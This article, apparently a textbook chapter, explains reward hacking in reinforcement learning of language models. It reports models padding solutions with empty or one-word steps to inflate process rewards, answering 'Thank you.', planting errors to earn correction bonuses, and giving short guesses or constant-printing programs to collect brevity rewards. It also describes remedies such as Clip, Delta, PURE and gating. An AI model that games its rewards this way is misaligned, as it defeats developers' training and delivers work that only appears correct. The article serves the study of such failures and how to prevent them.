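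A penalty may also protect the wrong abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that several methods reward an agent only for preserving its own abilities. A robot that can climb over a box would lose no abilities by leaving it in a doorway, even if a person in a wheelchair could no longer get through. They propose explicitly counting the effects on others, an approach they tested on small grids. The designer then has to decide whose abilities count and how much, which brings back some of the choices that a general penalty was supposed to avoid.

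## A language model paid for each reasoning step

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing may produce dozens of lines before it states an answer, and a program that checks the answer gives one reward at the end. Feedback is as scarce here as in Sokoban. A process reward adds feedback by scoring each step as well. If the designer simply adds up the step scores, the model can increase its total reward by writing more steps, whether or not they help to solve the problem.

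### How a step gets its score

The scores come from a process reward model, a second language model that reads the problem and the solution so far and rates the latest step. Some developers train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Gao, Xu and colleagues generated the marks automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They had a language model continue each sample solution eight times from each step, and marked the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

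Such a mark records whether a continuation can still reach the right answer after a given step. A line that reads "Step done" doesn't prevent this, so it will probably count as correct.

Gao and colleagues then trained language models with the reward

R = 5c + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K

where c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, K is the number of steps, and s_k is the score of step k, which is at most 1. A small penalty also discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. The sums below leave it out.

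Besides speeding up learning, scoring steps may discourage shortcuts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that finds it by guessing and testing gets as much reward as one that derives it, and more than one that gives up. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models guess and test on science problems, and suggests penalizing the process as well as the outcome. It leaves the training experiment that would test this to later work.

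### A return of 146

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested the model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised the share of problems solved from 24.9 to 30.6 per cent. When they added the step scores to the reward, the share fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training questions, and it fell further in later passes.

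Meanwhile the solutions grew much longer, with many more steps. One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's solution begins with headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contain no calculation and score between 0.93 and 0.98. Further down, each step is an emoji or a single word and scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42. Each step adds at most 1 to the return and a correct answer adds 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

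Six of the headings together earn more than a correct answer, which earns 5. One-word steps earn 0.12 each, so it takes 42 of them to earn as much. That is still an easy way to earn 5 for a model that solves fewer than a third of the problems.

To confirm that the scores were at fault, Gao and colleagues padded finished solutions by hand. They added empty steps at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence. The first two kinds of padding raised the sum of the scores far above the original solution's.

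Two common remedies failed the same test. One subtracts a penalty for every step, but repeating a step still raises the return if the step's score exceeds the penalty. The other averages the scores instead of summing them. Repeating a sentence then raises the return if that sentence scores above the average, and with enough repetitions of the last sentence, the padded solution had a higher return than the original. Rescaling the scores by their mean and spread only delayed the damage in training. The model solved 29.7 per cent of problems after two passes and 12.4 per cent after five.

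### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. Clip sets a threshold η and pays for step k

min(s_k − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold gets zero reward, and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward. Adding steps therefore can't raise the return, and adding weak ones lowers it.

Delta pays for each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

s_k − s_{k+1}

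The last step but one receives its full score, and the last step receives no process reward because the check of the answer already judges it. From step k onwards, the payments add up to

(s_k − s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} − s_{k+2}) + … + s_{K−1} = s_k

The return from step k is thus s_k, plus 5 if the answer is correct, however many steps follow.

The sum telescopes as it does in potential-based shaping, but with the opposite sign. Shaping would reward step k with the new score minus the old one, s_k − s_{k−1}. If the potential is zero at the end, those rewards add up to −s_{k−1} from step k onwards. The model has already written step k − 1 by then, so shaping would not affect its choice of step k. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to s_k, the score of the step the model is choosing. Delta is therefore meant to change the model's preferences, and shaping's guarantee doesn't cover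 it.

Delta subtracts the score of step k + 1 from the reward for step k, even though the model writes step k + 1 later. Training credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, so this subtraction never counts against step k + 1. If it did, it would cancel that step's own score. In effect, Delta trains each step on its own score and the final answer, much as MONA trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval.

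In this example, a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the last step states the correct answer. A padded version inserts 50 filler lines, each scoring 0.2, before the last step. The value of η is 0.7.

| Process reward | Whole solution, short | Whole solution, padded | Return from step 3 if the model finishes | Return from step 3 if it starts padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 7.6 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
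| Clip | 5 | −20 | 5 | −20 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Delta gives the two solutions the same total reward. But at step 3 the model still gets slightly more reward for writing a filler line, because every step except the last receives its own score. The gain is 0.2 instead of 10 and would hardly outweigh the risk of running out of space before the answer. Applying Clip first removes this gain, since a filler line then has a negative score.

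The table below gives the percentage of MATH problems that Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved after training with each reward. For the first column of results, the model always chose the most likely next word, and for the second, it sampled each word according to its probability.

| Reward in training | Likeliest word | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
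| With the sum of step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both repairs prevent the collapse, but they improve little on rewarding correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the models sampled words at random, Clip and Delta together gained between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points over the answer-only reward on all six models. When the models always chose the most likely word, the gain was less than a point on every model, and the answer-only reward did better on one.

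### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summation itself. Developers also use process reward models after training, to choose the best of many finished solutions, and there they usually rank each solution by its worst step. The method in the paper, PURE, carries this rule over to training. If step w has the lowest score of a solution with n steps, the return from step t is

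min(s_t, …, s_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame, because it helped lead the model there. Later steps receive neither credit nor blame.

In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results as usual:

s*ᵢ = sᵢ · exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−sⱼ/T)

Lower-scoring steps receive larger weights. As T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step receives all the weight, and the weighted sum becomes the minimum step score.

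Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response from their training runs. The model plans for three steps, calculates for six, and makes its first mistake at step 5. Their process reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. The table shows the return from each step, which serves as its credit in training. The last column uses T = 1, as in their illustration, although they trained with T = 0.1.

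| Step | Content | Score | Sum | Exact minimum | Weighted sum, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Correct calculation | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Mistake | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Correct calculation | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Mistake | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
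| 8 | Mistake | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Mistake | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and all the calculations less likely, including the correct ones, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. With the weighted sum, training makes every step less likely, with the largest drop for the first mistake.

Taking the minimum also removes the gain from padding, because extra steps can't raise the lowest score. The weighted version still allows a small gain. With T = 0.1, a single step that scores 0.5 gives a return of 0.5, and adding ten steps that score 0.6 raises it to about 0.58. But padding can't make up for a real mistake. If the worst step scores −0.5, adding a hundred steps that score 0.6 raises the return by less than 0.01.

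### Fewer steps instead of more

Removing a number from a list, on the other hand, can never lower its minimum. A full solution whose weakest step scores 0.6 earns less than a solution with a single step that scores 0.9, so training on process rewards alone favors writing as little as possible. Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking, two of which shorten the output in this way.

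Summing the rewards for each step encourages a model to plan without solving the problem. When asked to compute an expression with sines and cosines, one model wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to apply, but never put in any numbers.

In another kind of reward hacking, the model stopped writing blank lines, which the scoring program used to split solutions into steps, so the whole solution counted as a single step. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, an average subtracted from the returns to identify responses that did better than usual. They first subtracted the average score per step at every step. If that average is 0.2 and two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.8, a solution with one step is left with 0.6 and a solution with eight steps with −0.8. Computing the baseline per token (a word or part of a word) removed the advantage of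 using fewer steps.

The last kind was the most common when the model received process rewards alone. It wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A process reward model of this type reads from left to right, so its score for a line doesn't depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." is harmless as the opening of a solution, so it gets a high score, and with no other lines to score, that is also the minimum. The remedy was to check the final answer on some of the problems.

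The scoring model that Cheng and colleagues trained reached 57.5 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, against 56.5 for the best earlier result they cite, so a poor scoring model does not explain these failures.

In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum collapsed at step 25, even when the model was also rewarded for correct answers on some problems. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30, below the 39.5 it scored before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. However, a model trained with process rewards alone still began to hack them at step 270, when its process rewards rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The same happened in every experiment of this type.

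The table gives the average score on the five tests. In the last column, the model received process rewards for all problems and answer checks for a tenth of them.

| Model | Untrained | Answer checks only | Process rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

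These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any later collapse. The largest gain also rests on little evidence. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beats answer checks by 5 points, but 4.5 of these come from one test with 40 questions, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The gain in speed is clearer, since runs with process rewards needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

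Answer checks did not make training safe either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. Responses with wrong answers had been long and repetitive for some time without harming training. At step 361, the first long, repetitive responses with a correct final answer appeared. They passed the answer check, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself endlessly. The researchers tried using a program to find repeated strings of text and giving those responses no reward. The model then repeated itself in different words, which the program did not detect.

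Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that process reward models had been used in training with limited success. They noted that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Using a process reward model to choose among finished solutions is safer because the language model doesn't learn from the scores.

Developers have run into the same problem with other rewards for how a model works. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, describes a run in which developers added rewards for certain behaviours to a reward for correct answers. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The book recommends gating, which rewards the behaviours only if the answer is correct. For step scores, a gate would stop a model from earning 146 with a wrong answer, but it would not stop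 padding. The solution with 50 filler lines ends with the correct answer, so it would still earn 10 more than the short one.

### Planting an error in order to correct it

A designer can also reward improvement between two complete answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to answer a question, look for a mistake without outside help, and answer again. Under ordinary training, the model instead learned to give its best first answer and repeat it, which earned as much reward on the training problems as real correction would have.

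Their method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are correct and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10 in their experiments.

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −9 |

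A wrong answer followed by a right one earns more total reward than two right answers when α is above 1. If training maximized this total, a model that could answer correctly on the first attempt would earn the most by answering incorrectly first and then correcting the error.

The proof that potential-based shaping is harmless assumes that the agent doesn't choose its starting state. The bonus here looks like a change in potential, with α as the potential of a correct answer, but the starting state is the first answer, which the model writes. If the first answer also earned α for being right, two right answers would earn 12, and planting an error would still earn 11.

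Planting an error in the first answer can raise the total reward even if the second answer is rarely right. After training on MATH, SCoRe's first answers were right 60.0 per cent of the time and its second answers 64.4 per cent. At these rates, the average total reward is 0.600 + 0.644 + 10 × 0.044, or about 1.68. A model that always got the first answer wrong would earn 11 times its chance of getting the second one right, so it would exceed 1.68 with a success rate of only 16 per cent. If it saved its usual first answer for the second attempt, it would be right 60 per cent of the time and earn about 6.6.

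Kumar and colleagues prevent this by training each answer only on its own immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The first answer then earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it gets no credit for a later bonus. For the second answer, being right is worth 11 more than being wrong, whatever the first answer was. With a general discount factor, planting an error pays if

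γ(1 + α) > 1 + γ, or γα > 1

With α = 10, the exploit would therefore have increased the return at any discount factor above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, and the model went back to repeating its first answer. Because γα was then 0.8, below the threshold of 1, the run could not test whether a model would learn to plant errors.

In an earlier stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. This stage is mainly meant to make the model write two different answers, but it also keeps the model from drifting towards bad first answers before the bonus begins.

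Planted errors would lower first-answer accuracy. On MATH, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6 per cent in the original model to 60.0 per cent after training, both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6 to 64.4 per cent. On HumanEval, a programming test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, but this is a difference of only two problems out of 164. Second-answer accuracy on HumanEval rose from 56.7 to 64.6 per cent.

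Some training methods deliberately include errors. Before reinforcement learning, *S²R* (2025) trains a model on examples in which several wrong solutions come before a correct one, and each wrong solution is followed by a passage that recognizes the mistake. Harder problems get more wrong attempts. These examples teach the model how to correct mistakes, but they also give it practice in writing errors that it then corrects, so a later bonus for correction would need the same safeguard as SCoRe's.

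*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that the exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but gives no figure for how often. In its method, a model gives an answer, receives a challenge to it, and then gives a final answer, earning a reward if it corrects a flawed first answer. The paper checks whether first answers get worse during training, and they don't. It treats this check only as a safeguard, because first answers improved in every version of the training, including one without the reward.

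The paper also checks whether the model copied the challenger's answer, which can look like self-correction. The final answer matched the challenger's 69 per cent of the time in the version without the reward, but only 39 to 42 per cent of the time in the versions with it, so more frequent copying can't explain their better results.

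## A language model paid for being correct and brief

A developer can reward two qualities of the whole answer instead of scoring every step, for example by giving one point if the answer is correct and one if it is short. Both qualities are useful and can be checked by a program. But the model can get the point for brevity with a short guess, and models trained on the sum of two such rewards have often learned to do this.

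### Training on groups of answers

Most of the experiments on this problem use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. Answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and only correctness earns a reward, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Dividing by s keeps the updates similar in size from one problem to the next. It also means that multiplying every reward in a group by ten, or by a tenth, changes nothing.

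### Nine tokens an answer

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and a separate reward of 1 for using fewer than 200 tokens. They tested it on 1,498 other problems. Their main measure, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of four answers to a problem is correct. The last three columns of the table give shares of individual answers.

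| Reward in training | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct | Short | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.118 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.207 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.332 |

When trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the model stopped reasoning and filled in an answer template with a guess. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did the same. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, it replied "1" in eight tokens. When trained on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens.

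The guessing model gets a higher summed reward, averaging 0.207 + 1.000 = 1.207 per answer, compared with 0.503 + 0.199 = 0.702 for the model trained on correctness alone. If correctness is the true reward, this is reward hacking in the strict sense. If the developer values only answers that are both correct and short, the guessing model is the better of the two, though the gated model is better than both.

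The untrained model's low score may understate its ability. Its answers averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many must have run out of space before reaching a result. Learning to finish in time probably explains part of the improvement in every trained model, and it is why even the guessing model scores higher than the untrained one.

The evidence of damage is clearer for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, because they started with a pass@4 of 0.811 and 0.873 on an easier set of problems. Li and colleagues gave these models a bonus for negative final answers, to imitate a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5 per cent of the mathematics problems in their main experiments have a negative answer. After the models were trained on the sum of this bonus and the correctness reward, almost all their answers were negative and pass@4 fell to 0.081 and 0.075. Training on correctness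 alone raised pass@4 to 0.939 and 0.926.

They found the same failure in programming. The first reward was for passing all tests, and the second was for staying within a limit on processor time. They tried a limit of 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can meet, and one of 3 milliseconds, which none of the correct programs in the test set met. The table gives pass@4 on 185 test problems.

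| Reward in training | 1.7B model, 60 ms | 1.7B model, 3 ms | 4B model, 60 ms | 4B model, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Gated | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

All four models were worse after training on the summed reward than before it. Many of their programs printed a constant without reading the input. With the 60-millisecond bonus, the 4B model's programs ran for an average of 63 milliseconds, compared with 486 milliseconds after training on correctness alone and 434 with gating. However, 20.1 per cent of the programs from the summed reward were both correct and faster than a human reference solution, compared with 16.4 per cent for correctness alone and 21.5 per cent for gating. A developer who submits many programs and keeps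 only the fast, correct ones would therefore have lost little by using the summed reward.

### Why the easy component wins

Li and colleagues explain this with a model of a single decision between an easy action, a hard action and a third that never earns any reward. The easy and hard actions each produce an answer that is both correct and brief with probability η. In the remaining cases, the easy action's answer is brief but wrong. The hard action's answer is then correct but long with probability ρ, and wrong and long with probability 1 − ρ. Setting ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1 gives the following probabilities.

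| | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Expected sum of both rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The hard action is correct nine times as often, but its expected sum is lower by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09.

The theorem covers every rule that treats the two components alike, gives more reward for one success than for none, and never gives less for two than for one. Under any such rule, if ρ and η are both below 1, the probability of the easy action approaches 1 from any starting policy. The main step of the proof compares the two actions in matched cases. When both are correct and brief, they receive the same reward. In the remaining cases, the easy action always succeeds on one component, while the hard action does so only with probability ρ.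 An answer's advantage in GRPO never falls when its own reward rises, so the easy action has the higher advantage on average. Training also samples the easy action more often as its probability rises.

This can take a long time and look like progress at first. In one calculation, the policy starts with 5 per cent on the easy action, 45 per cent on the hard one and 50 per cent on the useless one. The hard action becomes more common because most of the group earns nothing, but the easy action then takes over and reaches 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. If the true reward is 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for brevity, the true reward rises and then falls towards 0.19, although always choosing the hard action would earn 0.83.

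The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers one problem at a time, with separate probabilities for three actions, whereas a language model's training on one problem affects its answers to others. It replaces random samples with their average effect and leaves out the limits and penalties that many developers use to keep updates small. Rewards are either 0 or 1, and the easy action always earns its reward. If brevity were the less reliable component, the same argument would favour the hard action. The result also describes the limit of endless training, so a real run may stop long before the easy action takes over. In one example with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the easy action took about a million updates to take over.

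### How standardization can cancel a weight

Giving brevity a smaller weight can raise the relative value of the hard action, but it did not reliably prevent collapse in training. In the model with two useful actions, the hard action has the higher expected reward whenever the weight on brevity is less than ρ times the weight on correctness. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, this holds for any ρ above 0.11. Li and colleagues trained both Qwen models with these weights, once with the brevity bonus and once with the bonus for negative answers, and training collapsed in three of the four runs.

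With the brevity bonus, the 4B model ended up correct 20 per cent of the time and always brief, for an average reward of 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1.000 = 0.28. The model trained on correctness alone would have averaged 0.47 under the same weights. Training with the bonus led to a lower score on the reward it was supposed to increase than training without it, so this collapse isn't reward hacking in the strict sense.

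GRPO can do this because it divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight answers. Group A has seven long wrong answers and one short wrong answer. Group B has six long wrong answers, one short wrong answer, and one long correct answer.

| Group and answer | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, short and wrong | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| B, short and wrong | 1.73 | −0.08 |
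| B, long and correct | 1.73 | 2.63 |

In group B, the smaller weight works as intended. In group A, the short answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation makes the short answer's advantage as large as that of a single correct answer among seven failures. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result, so the size of the brevity weight has no effect in groups without a correct answer.

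Such groups are common early in training. The untrained 4B model solved 4.9 per cent of the test problems on a single attempt. At that rate, a group of eight contains no correct answer 67 per cent of the time, and more often if some problems are harder than others. Training on any of these groups can make the model answer more briefly. As it reasons less, it finds fewer correct answers, and the weight matters in even fewer groups.

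The next table shows how far this reduces the range of safe weights when no answer can be both correct and brief (η = 0). It gives the largest weight on brevity, relative to correctness, at which training still ends at the hard action. The second column is for ordinary policy-gradient training, which uses the expected reward without dividing by a standard deviation. In the first GRPO column, training starts with 85 per cent of the probability on the hard action and 5 per cent on the easy one. In the second, it starts with 10 per cent on the hard action and 60 per cent on the easy one.

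| ρ | Policy gradient | GRPO, hard action more likely at first | GRPO, easy action more likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

Compared with ordinary training, GRPO tolerates larger weights on easy problems and smaller weights on hard ones. At ρ = 0.2 or below, Li and colleagues found no safe weight from either starting point, even down to 0.001. A training set usually contains both easy and hard problems, so a single weight has to suit the hardest ones.

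A separate series of runs on Qwen3-1.7B varied the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but in every run nearly all answers eventually became negative, and the model got only 2 to 3 per cent of problems right. Of the four runs with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, only the 4B model with the same bonus did not collapse. It kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but its run may have been too short to collapse. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the equal sum with this bonus, kept up with correctness-only training for most of its run before its accuracy fell from around 0.7 to 0.044.

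Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would preserve the weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the short answer in group A would have an advantage of 0.09, while a single correct answer among seven failures would have an advantage of 0.79. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the simple model, Dr. GRPO is safe at the same weights as ordinary policy-gradient training. But they used it to train language models only with equal weights, and both Qwen models collapsed, so those runs don't show whether a smaller weight would work in practice.

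### Minimums, constraints and separate scales

Taking the minimum of the two rewards, an option that Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016, gives no reward for an answer that is brief but wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because succeeding at only one objective earns no more than succeeding at neither. Yet with the brevity bonus, both Qwen models still ended up giving nine-token guesses. The minimum also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so a model that can't yet reason briefly gets nothing for reasoning, while a lucky guess gets the full reward. The 4B model's answers were both correct and brief, which is what the minimum rewards, 20.5 per cent of the time after training on the minimum and 33.2 per cent after training on the gated reward.

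A constrained method sets a target for one component of the reward and adjusts that component's weight during training. Li and colleagues required at least half the answers to be brief. The weight on brevity started at 0.5 and rose while the model missed the target. Once the model exceeded the target, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model still gave nine-token answers at the end, with a pass@4 of 0.222. A model that only guesses never produces longer solutions, so the correctness reward can't reinforce them.

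MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each component and adds them. This stops a component with widely varying rewards from dominating, but it also exaggerates a rare success on any component. In the model with ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO is safer than the plain sum if enough answers can be both correct and brief. When it started with 45 per cent on the hard action, it ended at the easy action with η = 0.1 but stayed with the hard one with η = 0.2. On the Qwen models, it collapsed in all four mathematics settings and left pass@4 below its starting value in all four programming settings.

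A penalty for moving away from the original model did not give a useful compromise either. The Qwen models collapsed with a weak penalty and hardly learned anything with one a hundred times as strong. Randomly leaving out the bonus for half the groups prevented the collapse only on the 4B model with the negative-answer bonus, where reducing the weight had also worked.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

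The method that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, chooses one component as the anchor and pays for the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness as the anchor and one bonus, the reward is

R = R_correct × (1 + λR_brief)/(1 + λ)

where λ sets how much brevity counts. With λ = 1, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. In group A, all eight answers then earn nothing and the model learns nothing from them. In group B, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the short guess −0.38.

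A wrong answer always earns the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can't be positive. In the example with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the easy action's expected reward falls from 1.10 to 0.10 and the hard action's from 1.01 to 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that, if ρ is above zero and η below 1, averaged GRPO updates now lead to the hard action from any starting policy and for any positive λ. They make the same simplifications as in the first theorem and assume that the anchor is the component the developer cares about.

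The size of λ matters little in practice. On Qwen3-1.7B with the brevity bonus, the share of correct answers stayed between 25 and 28 per cent as λ varied from 0.25 to 4. Summing rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers drove both Qwen models first to short answers and then to negative ones, leaving fewer than 2 per cent correct. Gating kept 82 per cent of the accuracy from correctness-only training in one model and 90 per cent in the other.

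Gating can still make a model worse at the task. A correct answer gets twice the reward if it is brief, so a model may accept a higher risk of error to shorten it. On Qwen3-4B, gating lowered the share of single answers that were correct by 6.5 percentage points. The loss was larger on the Llama models, where the brevity limit was 128 tokens. Both reached an accuracy of 0.766 when rewarded for correctness alone, but 0.657 and 0.627 with gating. On the larger Llama model, the plain sum and the minimum also avoided guessing and kept accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, so gating's advantage was small there.

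The gate also depends on the model getting some answers right. If the model never solves a problem, every answer earns zero, and the bonus can't provide the early feedback that developers wanted when they split the reward.

The experiments are deliberately simple. Li and colleagues designed the bonuses to be exploitable, and few developers would knowingly reward negative answers, though a limit on length is realistic. Their largest model has 30 billion parameters, and most of the comparisons use much smaller ones. In each experiment, one component of the reward clearly matters most. If an answer has to be both correct and safe, the developer could require both before giving any bonus, but such answers may be rare early in training, which is also the problem with using the minimum.

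### Choosing the component to trust

A developer who knows that correctness matters most can make it the anchor. When the choice is unclear, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each component for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original. The component that moves the model least becomes the anchor. They then discard the copies and start the main training from the original model.

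For each copy, they let it write answers and compare how likely it finds its own words with how likely the original model finds them. The distance is

D = E[log(π_copy(y)/π_original(y))]/E[length of y]

where y is an answer written by the copy and π(y) is the probability a model gives that answer. On Qwen3-4B, training on brevity gave a distance of 4.18 per token and training on correctness gave 1.01. With natural logarithms, this means that the copy trained on brevity typically finds each of its words about 65 times as likely as the original does, compared with about 3 times for correctness. The idea is that exploits often produce text that the original model would almost never write.

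The answers have to come from the copy, because the original's answers will hardly ever contain the new behaviour and the measure can miss it. On Qwen3-4B, using the original's answers gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have led to the wrong choice of anchor.

The test picked correctness in all eight combinations of two Qwen models and four tasks. In the closest case, the distance was 0.52 for correctness and 1.46 for negative answers. That margin is less secure than it looks, because the same model's distance for correctness was 1.01 in the brevity experiment.

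A component can have a small distance and still be unimportant. Suppose one component rewards polite language and the original model is already polite in every answer. All the answers in a group then receive the same reward, so training changes nothing, the distance is zero and politeness becomes the anchor. The gate would then reward correctness only in polite answers, which is nearly the same as rewarding correctness alone. But if wrong answers can also be polite, they receive the politeness reward and can again receive any bonus for brevity.

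### Weights that follow the model's progress

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, still add the rewards together but change their weights during training. They first trained a model on mathematics with equal rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and limited length. Between steps 35 and 40, the accuracy component fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the other two components together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

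Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to components that lag behind, vary a lot or have stopped improving. For each component i, it tracks a running average μᵢ, the spread σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. It then calculates

Sᵢ = ln(1 + exp(5(μ̄ − μᵢ)))

Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ

Pᵢ = ln(1 + exp(−5Δᵢ))

where μ̄ is the mean of all the running averages, and the formulas use the method's default settings. A tiny constant keeps the division in Vᵢ from failing at zero. With K components, the weights are

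wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σ SⱼVⱼPⱼ

Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.2, formatting and length both average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. Accuracy then receives a weight of 2.73 and the other two 0.14 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 0.27 in total, while a correct answer that fails on both earns 2.73. With equal weights of 1, the wrong answer would earn 2 and the correct answer 1.

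Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with equal weights and with two earlier rules for changing weights, one favouring low-scoring components and the other favouring the fastest-improving ones. The table shows average accuracy for mathematics, average correctness for answers with citations, and the overall score for open-ended requests, all out of 100.

| Task and model | Untrained | Equal weights | Better earlier rule | AMRP |
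|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 37.5 | 51.2 | 60.7 |
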